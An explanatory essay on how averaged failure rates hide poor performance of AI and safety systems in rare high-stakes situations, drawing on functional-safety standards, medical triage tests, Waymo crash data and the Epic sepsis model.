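# Averaged safety metrics for AI systems used only in high-stakes situations

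## Why an average can mislead about a system used in few situations

Developers, regulators and researchers usually express the safety of an AI system as an average. They run the system on a set of test cases, or watch it in service, and divide the number of failures by the number of cases or hours. They use the resulting figure, such as a failure rate of 0.3%, to compare products, track progress between versions and decide whether a system is ready for release.

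When a system matters only at a few moments, its average error rate comes almost entirely from occasions when little was at stake, and it can badly misrepresent how the system performs on the others. An aircraft's collision warning stays silent for nearly every minute of every flight. A hospital's sepsis alert matters for the few patients who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Officials might consult a language model about routine papers for years and about a military crisis once. Most people who open a chatbot want help with an email or a recipe, but a few are thinking about suicide. An average works well enough for many other systems. A spam filter, for example, does the same job all day, so its average error rate describes most of what its users will experience.

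A *situation* is a set of circumstances, such as a patient having an emergency, for which an evaluator reports results separately. It must be recognisable when the system acts, because nobody can act on a category that can be identified only in hindsight, such as "cases that turned out badly". The *use rule* determines when the system acts or when people consult it. It can be a line of code or a habit, such as a doctor opening the tool only when stumped. A *pooled average* is a metric averaged over all cases, whatever the situation. A *conditional failure rate* is the probability of failure given that a stated situation has arisen. *Severity* is the amount of harm a failure does.

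### The average as a sum over situations

Every pooled failure rate breaks down in the same way:

pooled average = sum over all situations of (frequency of the situation × conditional failure rate in it)

Reliability engineers have long used this sum. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) writes the failure probability of a machine-learnt aircraft component as a sum over all possible inputs, with each input that produces a wrong response weighted by how often it occurs. Grouping the inputs into situations gives the sum above.

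A situation can add no more to the average failure rate than its share of cases. If the system fails every time in a situation that makes up 1% of cases, those failures add one percentage point. If the situation makes up one case in 10,000, they add 0.01 percentage points, which is well within the sampling noise of a test with a few thousand cases.

Take two systems that face the same work, 99% of it routine and 1% of it crises.

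| | Share of cases | System A fails in | System B fails in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Crises | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Pooled average | 100% | 0.30% | 0.52% |

In 100,000 cases, A fails 299 times (99 routine cases and 200 crises) and B fails 515 times (495 and 20). A buyer who reads only the bottom row would pick A, but A fails ten times as often as B in a crisis. A's average understates its crisis failure rate by a factor of about 67, and B's by a factor of about 4, so no single correction works for both. If staff use the system only in crises, the bottom row doesn't describe the failure rate they will face.

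Experience does not easily correct this mistake. An office that handles 1,000 cases a year will see about one routine failure from A and five from B, so its staff have good reason to trust A more. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it warrants. They argue that routine success widens the gap, while severe failures are too rare to close it. Their argument draws on earlier research on automation and includes no new measurements, but the example of A and B is consistent with it.

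### The gap in real tests

The numbers for A and B are invented. The gaps found in real tests vary widely in size, and one good example is open to a reasonable objection.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool written cases and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Thirty of the cases had a single right answer, and the team ran each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool was right in 93.0% of responses to semi-urgent cases and in 48.4% of responses to emergencies. Over all four levels, it was right in 318 of 480 responses, or 66%, which is close to neither rate. Emergencies made up 13% of these responses. If they make up a smaller share of real users' questions, as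 seems likely, an average over real use would hide the tool's errors on emergencies even more.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the emergency figure rests on four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). They ran the same cases through six other leading models. With the original prompts, those models under-triaged the emergencies in 17% of responses, meaning they rated them as less urgent than they should have. Their error rate over all sixty cases was about the same, so the gap between emergencies and the overall average disappeared. When the models answered in free text, the emergency rate rose to 50%, but every response counted as a failure recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale treated as too slow. Fraile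 Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown its result to be wrong, but they have shown that a conditional failure rate from four cases is fragile.

"Emergency" is also too broad a category, because the conditional rate of 52% averages over situations that had little in common. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 emergency responses that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. In a supplementary test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no under-triage in 128 responses.

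Other tests suggest that the damage done by pooling varies a good deal:

- In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots answered questions about breathing problems. Under-triage over all cases was 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases it was 8%, 16% and 22%. The average understated the danger by a factor of about 1.7 for each model and still ranked them correctly.
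- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports under-triage in 23 of 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. High failure rates in emergencies are not a general law.
- *BoardSafety* (2026) tests whether models can judge if an operation on an electronic development board is safe. One model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 69% overall. On cases that left out information essential to the judgement, none of the six models tested scored above 19.5%; they mostly gave a definite verdict anyway.

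So an evaluator has to rule out a reversal like that of A and B, and can't do so from the average alone.

### Adding severity

A plain failure rate counts every failure as one. To bring in severity, multiply each term of the sum by the harm that a failure does in that situation:

expected harm per case = sum over all situations of (frequency × conditional failure rate × severity)

Suppose a failure in a crisis does 100 units of harm and a routine failure does 1. Then A's expected harm per case is 0.99 × 0.001 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.201, and B's is 0.99 × 0.005 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.025. The order has reversed, and A's expected harm is about eight times B's.

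The reversal hardly depends on the weight of 100, which is an invented figure. Over 100,000 cases, choosing B over A means 396 more routine failures and 180 fewer crisis failures. B is therefore the better choice if one crisis failure counts for more than 396/180, or 2.2, routine ones.

At least one published severity scale meets that threshold. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives low-severity violations by AI agents a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1, a ratio of 4. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), for which specialist physicians rated the possible harm of thousands of medical actions, also gives more severe errors more weight. The table below applies the ratio of 4 and three illustrative weights to A and B.

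| Weight of a crisis failure (routine failure = 1) | Harm from A per 100,000 cases | Harm from B per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain failure rate) | 299 | 515 |
| 4 (ratio in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*) | 899 | 575 |
| 10 | 2,099 | 695 |
| 100 | 20,099 | 2,495 |

B leads at any weight above 2.2, though the size of its lead depends heavily on the weight. In other comparisons, the break-even weight may fall within the range where reasonable people disagree, so it is worth calculating before anyone argues about the weights.

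*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also splits risk into the probability of a violation and its expected severity if one happens. With the weight of 100, A fails less often than B, but its average failure does about 67 units of harm, compared with about 5 for B.

A single system can also fail less often but more severely in one situation than in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines driving models under artificial disturbance. At stop signals, the model tolerated stronger disturbance before its errors exceeded the allowed budget than it did in ordinary lane keeping. Judged only by how easily the model failed, stop signals would therefore look like the safer scenario. But 11.8% of its failures at stop signals were of high severity, against 2.9% in lane keeping.

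Even when harms are weighted by severity, enough small ones can always outweigh a catastrophe. For this reason, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends reporting a severity-weighted rate of unsafe actions next to the plain rate, plus a separate count of critical events, for which it prefers a zero-tolerance rule. Civil aviation regulators avoid trading small harms against large ones. As Pai explains, they set a separate limit for each class of severity. One failure per thousand flight hours is allowable if the effect is minor, and the limit tightens as the effects get worse. Another option is to measure only the worst outcomes, for example with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss in a specified worst fraction of cases.

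### When the pooled average is the right figure

A pooled average is still the correct figure for a decision when the test contains the same mix of situations as actual use and the average weights each failure by its severity (or the failures are all about equally bad). A hospital group that must pay for every error its system makes, routine or not, should use this average. If it looked only at crises, it would miss the cost of B's additional routine failures.

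Both conditions usually go unstated. The software-reliability paper *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) states the first explicitly, assuming that the test set statistically represents the "operational profile", the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use. Most benchmark designers choose their mix of cases for other reasons, and that choice can determine which system ranks first. For example, an unweighted test would rank B above A if crises made up more than about 2.2% of cases. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether language models refuse dangerous requests. A permissive model scores well when most test items are safe, and a cautious one scores well when most are unsafe. Any single score therefore depends on an assumption about the mix and a judgement about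 which errors are worse, even if the test's designers intended neither.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often safety tests go beyond the plain rate. The team reviewed 210 benchmarks. They searched major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with preprints, for papers whose titles or abstracts combined "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming", then filtered the results by hand. Two of them coded a trial batch of ten to settle the definitions. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each assignment. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160 benchmarks, but they continued to 210 to make sure.

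Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79%, use the share of passes or failures as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels chosen. The sample is neither random nor complete, and Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative, but the counts could be well off and it would still be true that few of the benchmarks justify their severity levels. If a pass-or-fail benchmark publishes its results by category, readers can still work out conditional failure rates, but they can't tell how bad the failures were.

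Yu and colleagues also multiplied the rates at which models failed to refuse harmful requests in an existing benchmark by how often each kind of request occurs in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, failed to refuse similar shares of sexual requests (35%) and requests about violence or extremism (32%). But sexual requests are much more common, so the estimated failures on them make up about 2.1% of all queries, compared with 0.25% for violence or extremism.

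The same calculation shows why frequency alone is not enough. Self-harm appears in about one WildChat query in 2,000, and GPT-4 Turbo failed on 16% of such requests in the benchmark, which gives roughly 8 failures per 100,000 queries. Failures on sexual content are more than 250 times as common. A developer who prioritized failures by frequency would address self-harm last. Yu and colleagues therefore treat severity as another factor to multiply by, and they warn that WildChat is not a representative sample of users.

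### Three ways for the figure to go wrong

An average can mislead through any part of the sum, and it helps to keep three faults apart because they need different repairs.

An average can mislead because it has the wrong denominator. Failures per hour is a poor measure for a system that has something to do once in a thousand hours; its failures should be counted per opportunity to fail. An average can also mislead when failures are counted properly but the test has a different mix of cases from the one the system gets under the rule for when to use it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds both faults in public data on self-driving cars. Raw crash counts rise with the miles a company drives, and companies test on different routes and in different conditions, so neither crash counts nor reports of human drivers taking over can be used to rank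 the companies by safety.

The remaining problem is that the system's behaviour can change with the situation, and its conditional failure rate changes too. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Better counting can correct a wrong denominator, and reweighting can often correct a wrong selection of cases if someone knows the true mix of cases. Neither would have revealed the missing banner to an evaluator whose test cases never included laboratory results.

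## Counting failures per hour, per mile or per demand

Every failure rate divides a count of failures by an *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for failure, measured in hours, miles, users or demands. A *demand* is an occasion on which the system must act correctly. Which exposure to use depends on the question. A plant owner who wants to know how often to expect an accident needs failures per hour or per year, while someone in an emergency who wants to know whether the protection will work needs failures per demand.

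### Two scales in one standard

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Its main standard, IEC 61508, dates from 1998 and sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. As Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, the standard limits failures using two measures. If demands on the function arise less than once a year on average, the standard limits the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). If they arise more often, or the function works continuously as part of normal operation, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

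| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

To get from one measure to the other, multiply by the demand rate:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD

In Lundteigen's example, a function with a PFD of 0.005 faces one demand a year. That gives 0.005 hazardous events a year, or one every 200 years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The PFD and the hourly rate both fall in level 2. The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year because each hourly limit is the on-demand limit divided by 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year.

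The hourly and per-demand measures disagree when demands are rarer. Suppose another function faces one demand a century and fails half the time. It too allows 0.005 hazardous events a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That hourly rate falls within level 2, but a PFD of 0.5 is too high even for level 1. An insurer adding up expected accidents over many sites could treat the two functions as equals, provided the accidents are equally bad. Someone who has to rely on one of them when a demand occurs should not. An AI system that officials consult about one military crisis in a career is much closer to the second function.

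Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand gives the rate of hazardous events only while demands are rare. When demands are much more frequent than tests, the first failed demand exposes the fault and someone repairs it, so each fault causes at most one hazardous event. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is then the better measure.

### The on-demand figure is an average too

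Counting per demand removes the quiet hours from the denominator, but the PFD in the standard still averages over time. A shutdown valve that has seized looks exactly like a working one until somebody tests it or needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, work out the consequences for a component that develops such hidden faults at a constant rate of λ per hour and that engineers test every τ hours. If it was working at the last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is

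PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small

and the average over the whole interval is roughly λτ/2.

A component with 2 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, or about 0.9%. The PFD rises from zero right after a successful test to about 1.75% just before the next one. The average meets the 1% limit for level 2, but the PFD passes 1% after about 5,000 hours, so the component performs at level 1 for the last five months of every year.

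Staff are unlikely to notice, because on these numbers about 56 yearly tests will pass before one finds a fault. The average PFD corresponds to about 77 hours of lost protection a year, but most years have none. When a fault does occur, it lasts about six months on average before the test finds it.

The 0.9% figure is right if a demand is equally likely at any time between tests. If a plant tests every spring and all its demands come in the last month of winter, the chance of failure on those demands is about 1.7%. For a single component, bad timing can at most double the average. Redundancy lowers the average PFD but makes timing matter more. A function that needs any two of its three sensors fails only after two of them have failed, which tends to happen late in the interval. Its PFD just before the test is therefore three times its average.

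A shared cause can increase the chance of failure on demand much more than bad timing can. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that whatever creates the demand is independent of whether the protection works. Suppose that one demand in 20 comes from an event that also disables the protection. For example, a technician might use the same faulty procedure to calibrate a tank's ordinary level sensor and the separate sensor that should stop it overfilling. The protection then fails in 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0088 = 5.8% of demands, more than six times the advertised average of 0.88%, even though the equipment's own failure data are unchanged.

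Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, lists the usual causes of linked failures: identical components, the same surroundings, the same maintenance crew and the same software logic. Her remedy is diversity, such as a mechanical relief valve alongside an electronic shutdown system. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, 10% of the faults in a set of three sensors affect all three at once, and those faults account for about 87% of the set's PFD. Optimistic assumptions about testing also make the calculated PFD too low. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a pressure-protection function whose PFD is 0.00129 on the simplest assumptions. A larger allowance for common causes raises it to 0.00140, and allowing for faults that the tests miss raises it to 0.00339. The calculated risk reduction factor for the same equipment therefore falls from 777 to 295.

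Researchers dispute how much of this applies to AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that these methods assume random failures, such as a part wearing out, whereas software fails systematically, because of design flaws that remain until someone changes the design. Lundteigen notes, however, that engineers rarely remove systematic faults completely, so in practice they include these faults in their failure rates.

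Khlaaf is surely right about the formula. An image classifier doesn't seize up between yearly tests, so λτ/2 has no meaning for it. The probability of failure on demand still makes sense, because demands differ and only some trigger the flaw, but the evaluator has to average over kinds of demand instead of over time. Shared causes become a more serious worry. Fog that keeps a driver from seeing a pedestrian creates the demand for a collision warning, and it may also blind the camera the warning depends on.

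### False alarms need a different denominator

A collision warning that never stops sounding has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of zero, so an evaluator must also count false alarms. These occur on non-demands, when the system should stay silent. Process engineers count the two kinds of failure separately. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a text on safety-critical systems, treats the spurious trip rate, the rate at which protection activates without cause, as a separate measure from both PFD and failures per hour.

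Non-demands have no natural unit. Suppose a monitor checks a patient once a minute for a condition that arises once a year, and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. It is right on 99.9% of non-demands, but it gives about 526 false alarms a year, so roughly one alarm in 527 is real. If the manufacturer made it check every second and it still gave 526 false alarms a year, its error rate per check would fall to about 0.002%, but nurses would notice no difference. The number of false alarms per hour would stay at 0.06, or one every 17 hours, because it doesn't depend on how the designer divides time into checks. Aviation has a more natural unit, the encounter between two aircraft.

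A designer can nearly always reduce missed demands by making the system more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms, so the two rates mean little unless they are measured at the same setting. Nurses who hear 526 false alarms for each real one may also stop responding, which would raise the PFD of the monitor and nurses together without changing the monitor's own PFD.

### Waymo's crash rate and the freeway ban

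A driverless car performs its function continuously, so crashes per mile are a natural measure, and a better one than total crashes. Accidents involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the cars' crash rate per million miles is falling.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its estimate for comparable human drivers is 3.77, so its own rate is 82% lower. To calculate the human rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there, since crash rates are generally higher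 in dense areas. It then adjusts the human rate upwards, because roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. For both rates, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Counting crashes would make the human rate too low, because a collision between two human drivers would count only once while the miles of both cars were included.

These adjustments matter because human crash rates vary widely between cities. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. In an analysis of 50 urban areas, Waymo (2026) found that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Compared with the national average, an ordinary Boston driver would look about three times as safe. The matching is still incomplete. Crash rates are higher late at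 night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Operators of driverless cars reported even trivial bumps, which human drivers don't, so the researchers read the operators' crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They classed only 22% of the crashes as at least possibly reportable. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

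Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human one. Waymo's own figure for Austin through June 2026 is 84% fewer injury crashes. Both results may be right, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash.

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It opened freeway service in November 2025, and its cars had trouble with construction zones the following spring. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, issued a recall in June and returned to freeways in July. On November 11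 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways, after three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

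The 82% reduction is consistent with the ban. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, averaged over the surface streets where they drive, but almost no evidence about construction closures on freeways. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes. The published rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. If each of the three cars at Burlingame had also caused an injury crash, the reduction would still be 82%.

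The incidents show that Waymo's cars mishandled a recognisable situation where people may be standing in the road, and did so again after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. They don't give a conditional failure rate, which would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. They also don't show that the cars crash more than human drivers on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, provides human freeway benchmarks that would allow that comparison once Waymo's cars have driven enough freeway miles. But a freeway crash rate, like the present figure, would miss a harmless entry into a closure. The DMV has asked for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which would be more relevant.

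### Driver assistance on easy roads

The problem of exposure is worse for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, because the driver decides when to switch them on. Many drivers use them mainly on freeways, where driving is safer even without them. Waymo studied 50 urban areas and found that human drivers' fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

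Suppose that people drive half their miles on freeways, use an assistance system only there, and get no safety benefit from it. If the fatal crash rate is 1 on freeways and 2.3 on other roads, the rate for all driving is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.65. The rate with the system is therefore 39% below the rate for all driving, even though the system didn't improve safety. A manufacturer could publish that figure using only accurate numbers. A fair comparison would use freeway miles driven without the system, by similar drivers in similar cars and conditions. Even then, the result measures the combined safety of the driver and the system, since an attentive driver will have caught some of the system's mistakes.

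Public data can't settle the matter. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars, but as Lin and colleagues point out, the reports omit the miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate crashes per mile.

### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues sort the problems with such regulatory data into four mismatches between data and claim:

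- **Construct:** the event that gets counted is not the capability in question. A human driver taking over from a test car is an event; safe driving is a capability.
- **Exposure:** the count has no denominator, or the wrong one.
- **Domain:** the system operated under different conditions from those that the claim covers.
- **Capture and governance:** the result depends on who defines and records the events, and the company with the best data usually has an interest in the outcome.

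Lin and colleagues' remedy is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what would have to be true for the data to support the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim, rather than the available data, and specifies the evidence it needs. Lin and colleagues want this done before deployment because evaluators cannot recover exposure data that were never logged. A hospital that records every sepsis alert, but not the patients who developed sepsis without one, cannot work out how often its system missed a demand.

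The contract is a proposal, and Lin and colleagues do not test it on data. Applied to Waymo's 82%, it might look like this:

| The contract must specify | Waymo's figure |
|---|---|
| Capability and outcome | Avoiding crashes that injure someone |
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver |
| Domain | Surface streets in five urban areas with little snow |
| How the data arise | Mandatory crash reports for Waymo; police records for human drivers, adjusted for unreported injuries |
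| Access and independence | Waymo does the calculation and publishes the data behind it; Teoh and colleagues' separate study found a smaller reduction on a different outcome |

This is a good set of answers by the standards of the field, and the domain row alone would stop a careful reader from applying the figure to freeways. It would not have helped with school buses, which stop on ordinary streets well inside the domain in the table. According to CBS News, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several of its cars had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. A pooled average can satisfy every line of the contract and still hide such a failure. For a system that matters in only a few situations, the contract needs another line that names those situations and reports the exposure for each, such as the number of stopped school buses encountered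 or construction closures approached.

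## How deployment selects the cases a system meets

An evaluator who counts failures per demand can still get the wrong figure, because the demands in a test may differ from those the system meets in use. The use rule determines which cases reach the system. A *selection effect* is the resulting difference between measured and actual performance.

### The selection identity

L is the system's loss on a case, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, or some other number if failures differ in severity. U is 1 if someone uses the system on that case and 0 otherwise. When U = 0, L is the loss the system would have incurred if someone had used it.

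The product LU equals the loss on cases where the system is in use and zero on all others. The average loss in use is therefore

E[L | U = 1] = E[LU] / P(U = 1)

where E is an average over all cases and P(U = 1) is the probability of use. The covariance of L and U, which measures how strongly they vary together, is

Cov(L, U) = E[LU] − E[L] × P(U = 1)

Dividing the covariance by the probability of use, and substituting the first equation, gives the selection identity:

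E[L | U = 1] − E[L] = Cov(L, U) / P(U = 1)

The average loss when a system is used exceeds the pooled average by the covariance of loss (L) and use (U), divided by the probability of use. System A, from the earlier example, fails in 0.1% of routine cases and 20% of crises, and has a pooled average of 0.299%. Suppose staff use it in every crisis and at no other time. Then P(U = 1) is 0.01, E[LU] is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, and the covariance is 0.002 − 0.00299 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00197. Dividing by 0.01 gives a gap of 19.7 percentage points, and adding the pooled average gives 20%, A's failure rate in crises.

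The identity also applies when staff use the system less selectively. If they use it in every crisis and in a tenth of routine cases, A fails in 1.9% of the cases it gets and B in 0.6%. A's failure rate in use is higher than B's as long as staff use the system in fewer than about 45% of routine cases.

The effect of selection on the failure rate can be especially large for rarely used systems, because it is divided by the probability of use. Suppose staff use A on 1% of cases, and their selection rule has a correlation of only 0.05 with A's failures. A would then fail in about 3% of the cases it gets, ten times its pooled average. If staff used A on half of all cases, with the same correlation, it would fail in about 0.6% of them.

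The covariance can also be negative, as it is for a driver-assistance system that people switch on mainly on easy roads.

### How hard cases reach a system

A doctor who opens a diagnostic tool only when stuck brings it cases that are hard for doctors, which may or may not be hard for the tool. The doctor and the tool may both misdiagnose a rare disease with misleading symptoms. But if doctors mostly get stuck on drug interactions, and the tool has a complete database of them, the covariance between consulting the tool and the tool failing may be zero or negative. An evaluator can't tell from the tool's overall accuracy whether the cases doctors bring are hard for it, but could find out by having doctors attempt the test cases first, then reporting the tool's failure rate on those where they would have asked for help.

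Software can select cases in the same way. Many services use a cheap model for most queries and pass the difficult ones to a more capable model. Suppose 1,000 queries include 800 easy, 150 medium and 50 hard ones, and the capable model fails on 1%, 5% and 30% of them respectively. Its average failure rate across all 1,000 is about 3%. If the cheap model handles only the easy queries, the capable model fails on 11% of the 200 it receives. If the developer then improves the cheap model enough to handle the medium queries too, the capable model receives only the 50 hard ones and fails on 30%. Its observed failure rate has nearly tripled, although the model hasn't changed and the service as a whole may be better.

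A system's use also changes after release. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that patient populations, treatments and ways of recording data all change, so a medical model's measured performance eventually goes out of date. A hospital might also buy a tool for routine screening and find a year later that doctors mostly use it for puzzling cases. That shift would change both the covariance and the probability of use, even if the software stayed the same.

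### Outcomes that nobody records

Evaluators face a second selection because they can score only cases with a recorded outcome. The *selective labels* problem arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with a bail example from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). Only defendants whom a judge releases have a chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime, so evaluators can't check a risk score's predictions for those the judge detains. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

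Medicine has an older name, "verification bias", for much the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers could check only in patients selected for a definitive test. The selection identity also applies here, with "someone recorded the outcome" replacing "someone used the system". A published failure rate can therefore differ from the rate in use because the recorded cases differ from all cases, and because the cases in use do too.

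Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts has a good outcome. Retraining on those records alone pushes the model to the limit of its permitted range, which can be arbitrarily far from the model that would suit the whole population, because the records contain no data on rejected applicants that could correct it.

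A successful warning can also change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a system alerts on 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who also deteriorate. Its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 40%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents deterioration in half of the 40, the apparent PPV falls to 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the apparent sensitivity falls to 20 out of 30, or 67%. If treatment prevented all 40 cases, both figures would fall to zero.

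Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the observed PPV by about 65%. A hospital could get clean data by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but those patients would lose the alerts' protection. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding back the 20 prevented events restores the PPV to 40%. Their method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which rests on an untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not work for a system that updates its score every few minutes.

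### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from moments when an alert could still be useful (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024).

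Kamran and colleagues used records of 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766, or 4.9%, involved sepsis. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital had set it to alert at 6 or above. They analysed each patient's highest score in each of three periods. The longest ran until discharge, and the second ended when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The shortest ended before that if clinicians ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that they already suspected sepsis.

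| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to tell two groups apart. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. Becker's Hospital Review misreported the 0.87 as the model correctly identifying high-risk patients 87% of the time. That is closer to sensitivity, which was 79% over the same period and depends on the hospital's alert threshold.

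An alert is useful if clinicians learn something new from it in time to act. After they have ordered cultures and antibiotics, it mostly duplicates their own suspicion. Of the 3,766 patients with sepsis, the model flagged about 2,975 at some point in their stay but only about 750 before any sign of treatment. In the period before treatment, 5% of its alerts were correct, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis (4.9%), so a nurse would have learned almost nothing from an alert.

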